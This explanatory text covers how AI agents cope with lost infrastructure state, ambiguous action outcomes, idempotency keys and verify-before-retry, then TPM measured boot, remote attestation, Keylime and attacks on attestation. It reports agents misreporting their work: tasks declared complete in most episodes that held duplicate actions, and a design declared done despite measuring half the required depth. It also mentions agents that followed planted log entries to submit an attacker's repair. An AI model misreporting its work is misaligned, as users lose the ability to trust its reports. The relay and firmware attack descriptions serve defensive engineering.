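If Terraform's record is lost, Terraform treats everything in the configuration as missing and proposes to create it all again. Where names must be unique, the provider rejects the duplicates and the run stops, perhaps partway through. Otherwise Terraform creates duplicates, and the company might start sending orders to a new, empty database. If someone then tells Terraform to delete everything, it deletes the duplicates and leaves the originals running, because only the duplicates are in its record.

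A record that belongs to another system can cause more damage. Terraform normally proposes to delete any object that is in its record but missing from the configuration. Suppose an agent is working on the configuration for a small test system but loads the record for the live one. The live database is in the record but not in the configuration, so Terraform proposes to delete it. This happens even though the provider returns accurate data, because the agent has paired the wrong record with the configuration.

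A company can guard against losing the record by keeping it in shared storage that saves old versions, and it can rebuild a lost record by importing the existing objects. Terraform's list of proposed changes can also reveal a problem. If the list includes creating a system that already exists, the record is probably missing, and if it includes an unexpected deletion, the record or the configuration may be wrong. An agent that approves its own list can easily miss these signs.

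Many cloud providers offer deletion protection, which blocks the deletion of a database until somebody turns the protection off. It works even if Terraform's record is wrong, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to turn it off.

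## Should an agent repeat an action whose outcome it does not know?

An agent asks a payment service to send $200 and gets an error instead of a receipt. The service may have failed before it moved the money, or it may have moved the money and failed while replying. The agent sees the same error either way. Sending the payment again could pay the recipient twice, but not resending it could leave them unpaid.

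*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that faced this question. The user wanted to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments to Alex before doing anything else. In the other, it started the payments over and paid Alex twice. The extra $200 emptied the Venmo balance, so the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. The automatic scoring missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

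An agent can also fail by not repeating an action. *AGIBenchmark* ran 360 episodes designed to include an ambiguous reply. Agents reached the goal in 67 of the 180 episodes where the operation had taken effect, about as often as they did with a clear reply, but in only 14 of the 180 where it had not. Many agents may have taken the reply for success, though we can't tell from these totals how many did.

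### Why more acknowledgements do not help

The Two Generals problem shows why confirming every message always leaves one side unsure whether its last message arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army that will win if they attack the enemy together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B then won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

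Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages that is enough to produce one. It can't be zero, because B would never hear of the attack. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would attack too. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest.

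An agent is in a slightly better position than a general in the Two Generals problem, because one reply from an honest server is enough to confirm that its payment went through. But the server can't confirm that the reply arrived, and if the two sides exchange further acknowledgements, whichever sends the last one is left uncertain whether it arrived. They therefore need a way to act safely while one of them is uncertain.

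### Delivery guarantees and idempotency keys

Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats a message until it gets a reply, so the receiver may act on it twice. At-most-once delivery prevents this duplication but may lose some messages. *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* (Lampson, 1993) shows that avoiding both faults requires the receiver to write something to permanent storage for every message, so that after a crash it can determine which messages it has already handled. If that overhead is too high, Lampson usually prefers losing messages to duplicating them, because few messages are harmless when repeated.

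Setting a server's memory to a fixed size is idempotent, so at-least-once delivery suits it. A payment isn't, but an idempotency key can make it safe to repeat. The key is a unique value that the client attaches to a request and sends again with every retry. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for the IETF, set out how a server should respond:

- If the key is new, the server carries out the request.
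- If it has already finished a request with that key, it returns the earlier result.
- If it is still working on that request, it returns a conflict error.
- If the key arrives with different contents, it refuses the request.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions only if the server respects it. Jena and Dalal warn that a client can't assume a server will do so without knowing in advance. A server may also delete old keys and could then treat a retry as a new request. In *UndoBench* (2026), retrying after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the action in all 400 runs on workflows that had neither keys nor database constraints.

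A key prevents duplicates but doesn't by itself reveal what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. A version with keys but no way to look up the outcome made no duplicates but left all 100 outcomes ambiguous. The full version, which also had a lookup, left none ambiguous. Xu's software needs the lookup because it won't resend an action that its own records show as unfinished. A client that resends with the same key can get the outcome from the reply, if the server returns the earlier result.

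### Verify before retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine a key with a check. Their wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools, works like this:

1. It carries out the action with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits and then tests the postcondition, a statement of what must be true if the action succeeded.
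4. If the test returns true, it reports success. If it returns false, it repeats the action with the same key. If it returns unknown, it goes round again without repeating the action.
5. When it reaches its retry limit, it reports failure.

The postcondition has to cover the whole result. For an invoice, the wrapper checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a test that checked only whether the row exists would accept a half-written row. Engineers have to write such a test for each kind of action.

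The last step is flawed because the wrapper reports failure if every test returns unknown, even though the action may have succeeded. An agent that takes this to mean that nothing happened could repeat the action.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper against four kinds of failure:

- A timeout arrives after the request has gone out.
- A completed change doesn't show up in reads straight away.
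- Only part of an action takes effect.
- Another program changes the data first.

The tools were simulated, and every agent used the same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The two tasks were activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. The experiment had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level (three) and method (two).

| Task and fault level | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper |
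|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The wrapper clearly reduced duplicates, although two of the six reductions fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the plain-retry agent was told to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. The success score is lenient too. At the high fault level, all 25 customer runs with the wrapper counted as successful, though five contained a duplicate.

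A server that enforced one key throughout would have blocked those remaining duplicates, so some repeats presumably either reached a tool that did not check the key or carried a different one. The key is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time, so an agent that starts the same action again later may generate a new key.

In a separate trial on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full method with a version that checked but never retried. The check-only version succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full method succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, and the retry may have added little.

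### Requests that arrive late

A check can be accurate and still mislead the agent, because the original request may not have arrived yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a request times out. In one case it never runs, and in another it runs after a delay δ. A completed action shows up in reads after a time λ. If the agent always finishes the job within a time *T* in the first case, it must resend the request by then. When δ is greater than *T* + λ, every read up to time *T* is the same in both cases, so the agent also resends the request in the second case and the action happens twice. The indistinguishability argument therefore applies even when the server is honest.

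Li also ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Even the 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating such a request all duplicated the action, nearly always because they had waited for the documented lag in reads, which doesn't cover the delay in the request itself.

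Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. Automatically attaching a key to every request achieved it in 94%, in a small fraction of the time.

Agents used keys when they could, and offering a key on every request, with no other change, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 late-arrival cases where the agent reused its original key. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, and from two that made up a new key for the retry.

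Li re-tested the checking part of Mansoor and colleagues' method without the keys. The checks hardly changed the results for stronger models, which already checked on their own. A more elaborate layer raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates on late requests from 50% to 71%. The layer told the model that it would verify before any retry, and the model then asked a human operator for help less often. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with duplicates, so their users would have had little reason to look for any.

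### Checks before an action takes effect

Some actions are safe to repeat because the second attempt fails if the first one worked. In one of Xu's tests, the request moved a support case from one status to the next, and the server accepted it only if the case still had the old status. Even the simplest agent software never duplicated this change, though it duplicated every alert and ticket update in the same test.

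The way an agent describes a file edit can have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 edits to Python files. Edits that gave line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files after the text had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never did, because they failed when that text wasn't found. When a reply is lost, the first attempt may already have gone through and changed the file's length. Repeating the edit by line number would then change different text, while repeating it by quotation would usually change nothing because the quoted text is gone.

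Althoubi also built a tool that refuses an edit when the match is too short, ambiguous or weak. In 8,320 trials, it misapplied one edit without warning. But this strictness meant it completed only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a looser matching method.

Althoubi checked each shell command's syntax, whether its program existed, and whether that program accepted the given options. Together these checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. The first two alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. The checks don't test whether a command is wise, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder would pass. Althoubi assumes that nobody is attacking the system, so the checks can rely on what the machine reports about its files and programs.

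### An agent's claim to have finished

In *Done Is Not Correct*, computer-aided design agents had fewer silent failures and made more reliable claims when they had to measure their work before declaring it done. With this rule, 96% of their "done" reports were correct, compared with 64% for agents given a single attempt and 68% for agents that got the same measurements but could declare a new version done before seeing its measurements.

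The measurements didn't show whether a part met its specification, so an agent could still ignore them. One agent designed a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole should have been 30 mm deep. The software reported 15 mm, and the agent noted that this was half the required depth but still declared the part done. A stricter rule would let a program compare the measurement with the specification and reject the agent's claim.

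### When the server's answer is false

The design agents got their measurements from a geometry program that nobody had tampered with. In remote management, the machine that carries out the action often answers the check as well. If an attacker controls it, verify-before-retry can go wrong in either direction:

| Answer to the check | The action happened | The action did not happen |
|---|---|---|
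| "Done" | Agent correctly stops | Failure stays hidden |
| "Not done" | Agent repeats it and may cause a duplicate | Agent correctly tries again |
| "Unknown" every time | Agent wrongly reports failure | Agent correctly reports failure |

Suppose a compromised shop server passes an agent's refunds to a bank. It forwards a $200 refund, withholds the bank's reply and then answers "not done" each time the agent checks. The agent retries with the same idempotency key, but the server can replace the key before forwarding the request, so that the bank treats it as new. With a limit of *N* retries, the customer can receive up to *N* + 1 refunds, so a limit of three allows up to $800 in refunds. A false "done" is easier to forge and harder to notice. If the agent has requested a security patch, a single false "done" leaves the vulnerability unpatched.

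An outside check therefore needs a record the suspect server can't write to or filter, such as the bank's own list of refunds, which the agent fetches directly. The record also has to identify this refund by a reference number the server can't change. Otherwise the agent could mistake an earlier $200 refund to the same customer for the new one.

A missing entry is harder to interpret, because the refund may still be on its way. Li tested a recovery layer that could always read the true current state, and it still produced exactly one effect in only about 80% of episodes with faults. A compromised server can delay a request indefinitely, so its promises about delays are unreliable. For a retry to be safe, the bank would have to reject requests after a deadline or accept only one refund for each order number. The second rule makes the order number an idempotency key that the bank enforces,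 so it works even if the shop server ignores or changes every key it receives.

Without such a record or rule, the agent has to decide which mistake would do less harm. For the refund, it should stop and tell a person that the outcome is unknown, because a late refund is usually easier to fix than a second one.

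## How can a machine prove which software it started?

An attacker who controls a shop server's software can make it give a false answer about a refund. An agent would like evidence about that software before trusting the answer, and the software's own report isn't enough. Measured boot collects such evidence during start-up. Each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most PCs and servers contain. Later software can add to the chip's record but can't rewrite it. In remote attestation, another machine obtains that record and checks it.

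### Hashing each component before it runs

A computer starts in stages. The firmware sets up the hardware and loads the boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Measured boot adds a step before each handover:

1. A small first component, which attackers can't easily change, hashes the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and runs the firmware.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, sends the hash and runs the boot loader.
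3. The boot loader hashes the kernel, sends the hash and runs the kernel.

Engineers call each hash a measurement. The first component is a root of trust, because nothing trustworthy runs early enough to measure it. The manufacturer typically vouches for this component (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*).

The TPM keeps the measurements in 24 registers. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, give the rule for updating one:

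new = H(old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Software can't write a value into a register directly, and the registers that record start-up go back to their initial value only when the machine restarts. If *F*, *B* and *K* are the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel, and all three go into one register that starts at zero, the register takes these values:

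- R₁ = H(0 ‖ *F*)
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ *B*)
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ *K*)

A toy version of H multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing the result by 97. In this example, *F* = 12, *B* = 40 and *K* = 71.

| Measurements, in order | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 40, 71 (all genuine) | 12 | 63 | 22 |
| 12, 41, 71 (altered boot loader) | 12 | 64 | 32 |
| 12, 71, 40 (genuine, wrong order) | 12 | 94 | 10 |

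The order matters because each result feeds into the next. To hide the altered boot loader, an attacker would have to bring the register from 32 back to 22 by sending one more measurement. A measurement of 90 would do this with the toy function, but with SHA-256, a common hash function, finding such a measurement would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses. Nobody can make that many, so the entry for the altered boot loader stays.

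An altered boot loader can still run an altered kernel and send the TPM the hash of the genuine one. But by then the firmware has recorded the boot loader's own hash. The same reasoning works at any stage. If any unapproved components ran, an approved component started the first of them and measured it beforehand, so its true hash is in the register. Every later entry may be false, but that hash is enough for a verifier to reject the machine.

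The argument depends on approved software measuring everything it starts. Lacko and Švenda checked part of this by running Linux in a virtual machine with a software TPM and intercepting every command between the two. They started each test system 1,000 times for each version from 245 to 258 of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions. The commands agreed with the machine's own logs. However, an unmeasured component produces no command and no log entry, so this agreement doesn't show that everything was measured.

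Real machines also spread their measurements over several registers. The firmware and its settings go into registers 0 and 1, the boot loader into 4, and the operating system uses 8 to 15. The final values therefore determine the order of entries within each register but not between registers.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot checks the signature on each component before running it, and usually halts the machine if the check fails. Measured boot only records each component before running it. A malicious boot loader will still run, and the malware can operate for months if nobody requests the record.

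Secure boot has a different weakness, because an old signature remains valid after people discover a hole in the software. *Attestation Security*, the security guide for the open-source attestation tool Keylime, warns that attackers have replaced boot loaders with old, vulnerable versions signed by a recognised vendor. Vendors struggle to revoke the signing keys because this would stop many legitimate machines from starting. The old version has a different hash from the current one, so a verifier that examines the measurements can reject it. The guide recommends checking the hashes instead of relying on secure boot, though a machine can use both, as Windows does.

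### An attestation exchange

Birkholz and colleagues' overview, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334, gives names to the parties in an exchange. It is an informational document and not a formal internet standard, but its vocabulary is a convenient one. If an AI agent is about to change a server, the roles might fall like this:

| Role | Who plays it | What it supplies |
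|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server, including its TPM | Evidence |
| Endorser | The TPM's manufacturer | A certificate for the chip |
| Reference value provider | The makers of the firmware and operating system | Hashes of approved versions |
| Verifier | A checking service on another machine | A judgement of the evidence |
| Relying party | The AI agent | The decision to act or not |

With a TPM, the exchange runs as follows:

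1. The verifier sends the server a nonce and a list of the registers it wants.
2. The TPM signs those registers' values together with the nonce. The result is a quote.
3. The server returns the quote with its event log, a list of the individual measurements and what each one describes.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the origin of the signing key.
5. It replays the log, starting from the registers' initial values and applying the update rule to each entry. The results must equal the values in the quote.
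6. It compares each entry with the reference values.
7. It sends its judgement to the agent, which decides whether to go ahead.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the event log or the program that sends it. Suppose the server with the altered boot loader sends a clean log listing 12, 40 and 71. Replaying that log gives 22, but the quote contains 32, so the verifier rejects the evidence. If the server sends the true log, the replay matches the quote, but 41 isn't among the reference values. The server can't get its TPM to sign 22, so it can't answer as a healthy machine would. A protected key therefore defeats the indistinguishability argument, provided the server can't obtain a quote from a healthy machine.

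Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to get the judgement. In the passport model, the server obtains it from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the agent, which forwards it to the verifier. Passports save work when many parties ask about the same server, but the server can keep presenting a passport after the server's condition has changed. An agent about to make an irreversible change should prefer the background check, or at least refuse old passports.

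Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of Remote Attestation*, proposed five principles for judging any such scheme. The exchange above meets them unevenly:

- Fresh information: evidence should describe the running system. The nonce guarantees a new quote, but the measurements in it may date from a restart a year ago.
- Comprehensive information: the mechanism should be able to deliver a full account of the machine. Measured boot covers only what ran during start-up.
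- Constrained disclosure: the attester should control who receives which measurements. An event log lists exact software versions, which would help an attacker choose an exploit, so the server should check who is asking.
- Semantic explicitness: the evidence should have a stated meaning. A hash has none until a reference value links it to a known program.
- Trustworthy mechanism: the verifier should have evidence that the attestation mechanism itself deserves trust.

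### Linking the key to a real chip

The last principle matters because anyone can generate a key, write a program that imitates a TPM, and sign whatever register values they like. The defence starts at the factory. Each TPM has an endorsement key, whose private half stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the public half. *Peacock* (2026) notes that the endorsement key can't sign quotes. The TPM generates a separate attestation key for that, and the verifier has to establish that both keys are in the same chip:

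1. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key.
2. It makes up a secret and encrypts it with the public endorsement key, in a package that names the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the package only if it holds both the private endorsement key and the attestation key that the package names.
4. The server returns the secret, or uses it in the next quote, and so shows that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM.

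The certificate shows that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't identify the computer the chip is in. According to Keylime's guide, the tool doesn't verify a machine's identity by default either. An agent that asks about the payroll server could therefore receive a valid quote from the server beside it. The company can prevent this by keeping an inventory that links each server to its key, or by buying machines whose manufacturer certifies a key together with the serial number. The inventory can't rely on the name a server reports for itself.

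### Measuring files after start-up

A server may run for months after its kernel starts, and an attacker could install a program at any time. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), proposed in 2004, continues the chain of measurements after boot. Under a suitable policy, the kernel hashes each program, shared library and kernel module before using it, adds an entry to a list and extends register 10.

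Steffen, in *The Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture and TPM-Based Network Endpoint Assessment*, used IMA to address the lying endpoint problem in network access control. The first entry in IMA's measurement list is a hash of TPM registers 0 to 7, which ties the file measurements to the start-up measurements. Each later entry combines a file's hash with the file's name. An Ubuntu 12.04 machine had made about 1,200 measurements by the time its user logged in, including some 700 libraries and 60 kernel modules. In under 20 seconds, a server could collect these measurements, compare them with those from a clean system and decide whether to admit the machine.

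The resulting list is better evidence of what hasn't run than of what has. The TPM doesn't check who sends it a measurement, so a malicious program may be able to append the hash of any file, but it can't remove an entry. If the list contains only approved hashes and the kernel is sound, no unapproved program covered by the policy has run since the restart. But when an agent has patched a library, finding the new version's hash on the list doesn't prove that the patch is in use. Malware may have added that entry, or a program that started earlier may still have the old version in memory.

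All this relies on the kernel, which makes the measurements. The start-up log shows that the machine loaded an approved kernel, but an attacker who later exploits a flaw in that kernel can run unmeasured programs. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews several extensions of IMA and finds that they still depend on a correct kernel.

IMA can also block files. In its appraisal mode, the kernel compares a file with a stored hash when something reads it, much as secure boot checks the start-up software.

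### Checking a fleet with Keylime

A company with thousands of servers needs software to run these exchanges. Keylime, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory originally developed, is one such tool. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe its four parts:

- A program on each server collects the logs and requests quotes from the TPM. Keylime calls this program the agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.
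- The registrar records each server's keys and checks that the attestation key belongs with the endorsement key.
- The verifier judges the evidence and sends out a notice when a server fails.
- The tenant is a command-line tool with which administrators enrol servers and set policies.

The verifier repeatedly requests quotes of register 10 and compares the file measurements with a list of approved hashes. If a program has the wrong hash, the verifier marks the server as failed, and other systems can then revoke its encryption keys or cut it off from the network. Peters and Almasi (2021) report that hardware in IBM's cloud must pass Keylime attestation before it runs any customer's work, and that attestation continues afterwards.

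*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that Keylime took less than a second to detect a running script that wasn't on the approved list. It also found that measuring files caused no noticeable slowdown when compiling a Linux kernel, which opens a great many files. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports longer times for a full attestation with Keylime, about 12 seconds for the first and under 3 seconds for repeats. Even a one-second response comes after the script has started, so it can't undo any deletions the script makes in that second.

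### Keeping the reference values up to date

Checking the hashes is simple compared with knowing what they should be. Sasaki and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation under Keylime. Ruffin and colleagues also found five ways for attackers to evade the file measurements. Automatically generating the policies that list the expected hashes eased these problems.

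Some false alarms are not caused by a changed program. According to change notes published by AlmaLinux, a developer patched Keylime in August 2025 because newer versions of shim, a small boot loader, logged a list of the vendor's keys in a different form. Machines with that list had been failing attestation although nobody had tampered with them. An earlier bug, which Red Hat has since fixed, made a machine fail when one script ran quickly after another.

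Steffen had the opposite problem, where several versions of a library had the same file name but different hashes. A verifier has to accept more than one hash for such a name. Unless someone removes outdated hashes from the list, the verifier will also accept an old version with a known security hole.

The locations of measurements and their log entries also vary. Lacko and Švenda found that systemd's boot loader recorded the kernel's start-up options in register 8 for years before the documentation mentioned it, and that version 251 moved the measurement to register 12. IMA and some of systemd's services keep their entries in files separate from the main event log, so a verifier that requests only the main log can't replay registers 10, 11 or 15 and may reject a healthy machine.

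For an AI agent, the most common cause of a failed check may be its own patches, since each one changes a hash. The safe sequence is to add the new version's hashes to the approved list, install the patch, restart the server, obtain a new quote and then remove the old hashes. The new hashes should come from the software's maker, through a channel the agent can't alter, and not from the agent itself. The agent could be tricked into installing an attacker's package by a false log entry like the ones Pasquini and colleagues planted, and if it also controlled the list, it could approve that package.

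This upkeep may help explain why attestation is not more widely used, despite its advantages. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck (2026) reviewed 110 publications and concluded that attestation gives stronger assurance than a machine's reports about itself. They also found that few zero-trust networks, which check a device's health before giving it access, have adopted it.

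### Confidential virtual machines

Many of the servers that agents manage are cloud virtual machines, which normally have no TPM chip of their own. Instead, the provider supplies a virtual TPM implemented in software, and no certification scheme exists for virtual TPMs. Keylime's guide points out that a customer who relies on one is in effect trusting the provider's entire infrastructure.

A confidential virtual machine reduces that dependence. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and protects it from alteration, even by the hypervisor (the provider's software that runs virtual machines). The processor also measures the machine's initial contents and signs a report of them with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) note that the hardware measures only what is present at loading, so software added later must be measured another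 way. According to Keylime's guide, many providers' versions still require trust in the hypervisor or another of the provider's components.

Protected code can also receive false input. Sasaki and colleagues study enclaves, which protect part of one program instead of a whole virtual machine. An attacker can call a genuine enclave from a malicious program, and the enclave will still pass attestation because its own code hasn't changed.

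### Omega and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent's behaviour depends on much more than its operating system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and attests to the components that affect their behaviour.

In Omega's design, the processor first measures a small trusted monitor. The monitor contains a virtual TPM, measures the rest of the platform as it starts, and halts the start-up if a measurement doesn't match its reference value. A user then sends a nonce and receives a report signed by the processor. The report covers the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's own attestation report, and a hash of a public key. The user and the platform use that key to set up encryption, so nobody can divert the conversation to a different machine after the check.

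Omega next measures the agent's code, the language model, any adapters (small sets of weights that adjust a model) and the policy on what the agent may do. For each task, it adds measurements of the user's input, the user's policy and the result. The user gets these in a second report with a new nonce. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because Omega reuses the measurements that haven't changed.

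The reuse matters because full attestation is slow. It took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, plus about 0.2 for the input and output. A first task would need nearly 26 seconds of attestation, while a later one that reused everything else might need only the 0.2 seconds for its input and output.

Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof covers the protocol and assumes the hardware's attestation works. The prototype is less complete than the design, since its evaluation ran without trusted boot or the privilege levels meant to keep agents from accessing the monitor.

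In Omega, the AI agent's platform is the attester, but when an agent checks a server, the agent is the relying party. Both checks can be useful in the same job. Birkholz and colleagues describe dangerous industrial equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation, and a company could protect a database the same way.

A command can be bad even when we know which model sent it. The GPT-4.1 agents that submitted an attacker's repair were running the intended model and code, so they could have passed every check. Omega can limit the damage by enforcing the policy it has measured. For example, a policy can allow an agent to call a purchasing tool only once per task, which would block a duplicate order regardless of why the model attempted it.

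### What a valid quote establishes

Suppose a verifier sends a nonce at time *t*₁ and receives a quote at time *t*₂, and every check in the exchange succeeds. If the TPM works as specified and nobody can break the cryptography, an agent may conclude the following:

*At some moment between t₁ and t₂, the TPM that holds this key contained these register values. Since its registers were last reset, it had received exactly the measurements in the log, in that order within each register, and every one of them was on the approved list.*

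That is a statement about measurements. To turn it into one about software, the agent has to assume four more things:

- The first component measured the next one honestly.
- Every approved component measured whatever it started, before starting it.
- The TPM belongs to the machine that the agent intends to change.
- Nobody has physically interfered with the chip or its connections.

The agent may then conclude that the machine started only approved software in the stages those registers cover. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* defines attestation more broadly, as determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and is "running known software without unauthorized modifications". A quote is better evidence of what the machine started than of what it is running, because an attacker can alter a program in memory after the kernel has measured its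 file.

In the possible-states test, a valid quote rules out the states in which the machine started with its firmware, boot loader or kernel altered. It leaves those in which an attacker has since exploited the approved kernel, an approved program has an undiscovered fault, somebody has entered the wrong settings, or the disk is full.

The agent that wants to delete server B doesn't know whether B is a spare replica or the only good copy of the customer records. B runs the same approved software in both cases, so it can produce a valid quote either way, and deleting it remains unsafe. The quote does give the agent more reason to believe B's report of its role, but only if nobody has taken over B's operating system since it started and the report comes from the same machine as the quote.

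## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

A server can pass every check in an attestation exchange and still be unsafe to act on. The approved software may have undiscovered flaws or be attacked later. The quote may also describe a different machine, or the same machine a month ago, and an attacker may hold the key that signed it.

### Approved code that misbehaves

A hash identifies a program but doesn't describe what the program does, so it stays the same when somebody finds a security hole in the program.

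Approved software can also do harm when it works as designed but processes input that was not measured. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe an example called BadAML, which Takekoshi and colleagues published in 2025. When a virtual machine starts, its host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs for the kernel to run. A confidential virtual machine's start-up measurements don't cover these tables, so a malicious host can use them to run its own code inside the kernel while the attestation report still shows the kernel that the customer approved.

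*Turtles All The Way Down* (McCune, Perrig and colleagues) describes a "semantic gap" between a list of programs and a decision to trust the machine. Even listing the acceptable configurations is hard. If a configuration is the sequence of programs loaded since the last restart, a computer with only ten installed programs has 9,864,101 possible configurations. A verifier can avoid this by checking each program separately, but then it misses problems that arise when two approved programs interact.

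Property-based attestation replaces the list of hashes with a statement about the machine, such as "has every current security patch". Someone the verifier trusts examines the possible configurations and certifies the ones that have the property. The machine then proves that it has a certified configuration without revealing which one. This is closer to what an agent needs to know, and an attacker can't use it to learn which software versions to target. But the result is only as reliable as the examination, and if the software has an undiscovered hole, a certificate that it is secure is wrong from the start.

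Semantic attestation, which Haldar and colleagues proposed in 2004, relies on a measured layer that checks the programs running on it. The layer is a virtual machine in the Java sense, a program that runs other programs. It might report, for example, that a program can't open network connections, whatever the program's hash. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related system, PRIMA, which extends file measurement to cover how information flows between programs. These methods suit properties that the layer can observe or enforce. They can't show that a refund went to the right customer. The verifier also still identifies the layer itself only by its hash.

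### Attacks after the measurement

Shen and Qin list several attacks on confidential virtual machines that begin after a valid start and don't change the start-up measurements. In Heckler and WeSee, the hypervisor sends interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work) and corrupts the virtual machine through the code that handles them. CacheWarp returns part of a virtual machine's state to an earlier value. StackWarp, from 2026, can redirect the program the virtual machine is running.

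AMD has released updates against CacheWarp and StackWarp, and its attestation reports include version numbers that show whether a host has installed them. A verifier can therefore reject hosts with known vulnerabilities of this kind, but it cannot detect vulnerabilities that nobody has reported.

Run-time attestation collects evidence while a program is running. In one form, control-flow attestation, the machine records the jumps the program makes from one part of its code to another, and the verifier checks that the code allows that path. If an attacker makes the program jump somewhere unexpected, the jump appears in the record.

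A program that makes a million jumps a second, recorded at four bytes each, would produce a record of about 346 gigabytes a day. Hashing the record shrinks it, but the verifier then has to work out which hashes a healthy run could produce. This form of attestation also misses attacks that change a program's data without changing its path. If an attacker alters the amount of a refund in memory, the program may follow the same steps as it would for a genuine refund.

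A less demanding method is to monitor the program from outside. *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006) proposes a monitor in a separate, privileged virtual machine that checks the other virtual machines for missing patches and signs of intrusion. When a machine fails a check, the monitor records that machine's certificate as invalid in the TPM's log, so the problem shows up in the next quote. A user who connected earlier doesn't find out until they request another quote, unless the monitor also cuts the connection. The monitor can only report an intrusion it recognises, and an attacker who controls the hypervisor could disable it.

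### A genuine answer from the wrong machine

A nonce proves that a quote is new, but it doesn't prove which machine the quote came from. Salowey and Hanna's analysis, published as RFC 6813, explains how an attacker can exploit this to get an infected laptop onto a company network:

1. The infected laptop connects to the company's server and asks for admission.
2. A clean laptop connects to a different server, which the attacker controls.
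3. The company's server sends a challenge to the infected laptop, which passes it through the attacker's server to the clean laptop.
4. The clean laptop returns a truthful answer, and the attacker passes it back.
5. The company's server finds nothing wrong and admits the infected laptop.

A compromised machine can pass an attestation challenge to a healthy one and return the healthy machine's answer as its own. Salowey and Hanna call this the NEA Asokan attack, after N. Asokan, who with two colleagues described a similar attack on login systems in 2002. It works even if a trusted chip signs the answer, because the signature is genuine. Goldman and colleagues describe the same problem with servers, in which a compromised server correctly proves its own name, then passes the challenge to a healthy server.

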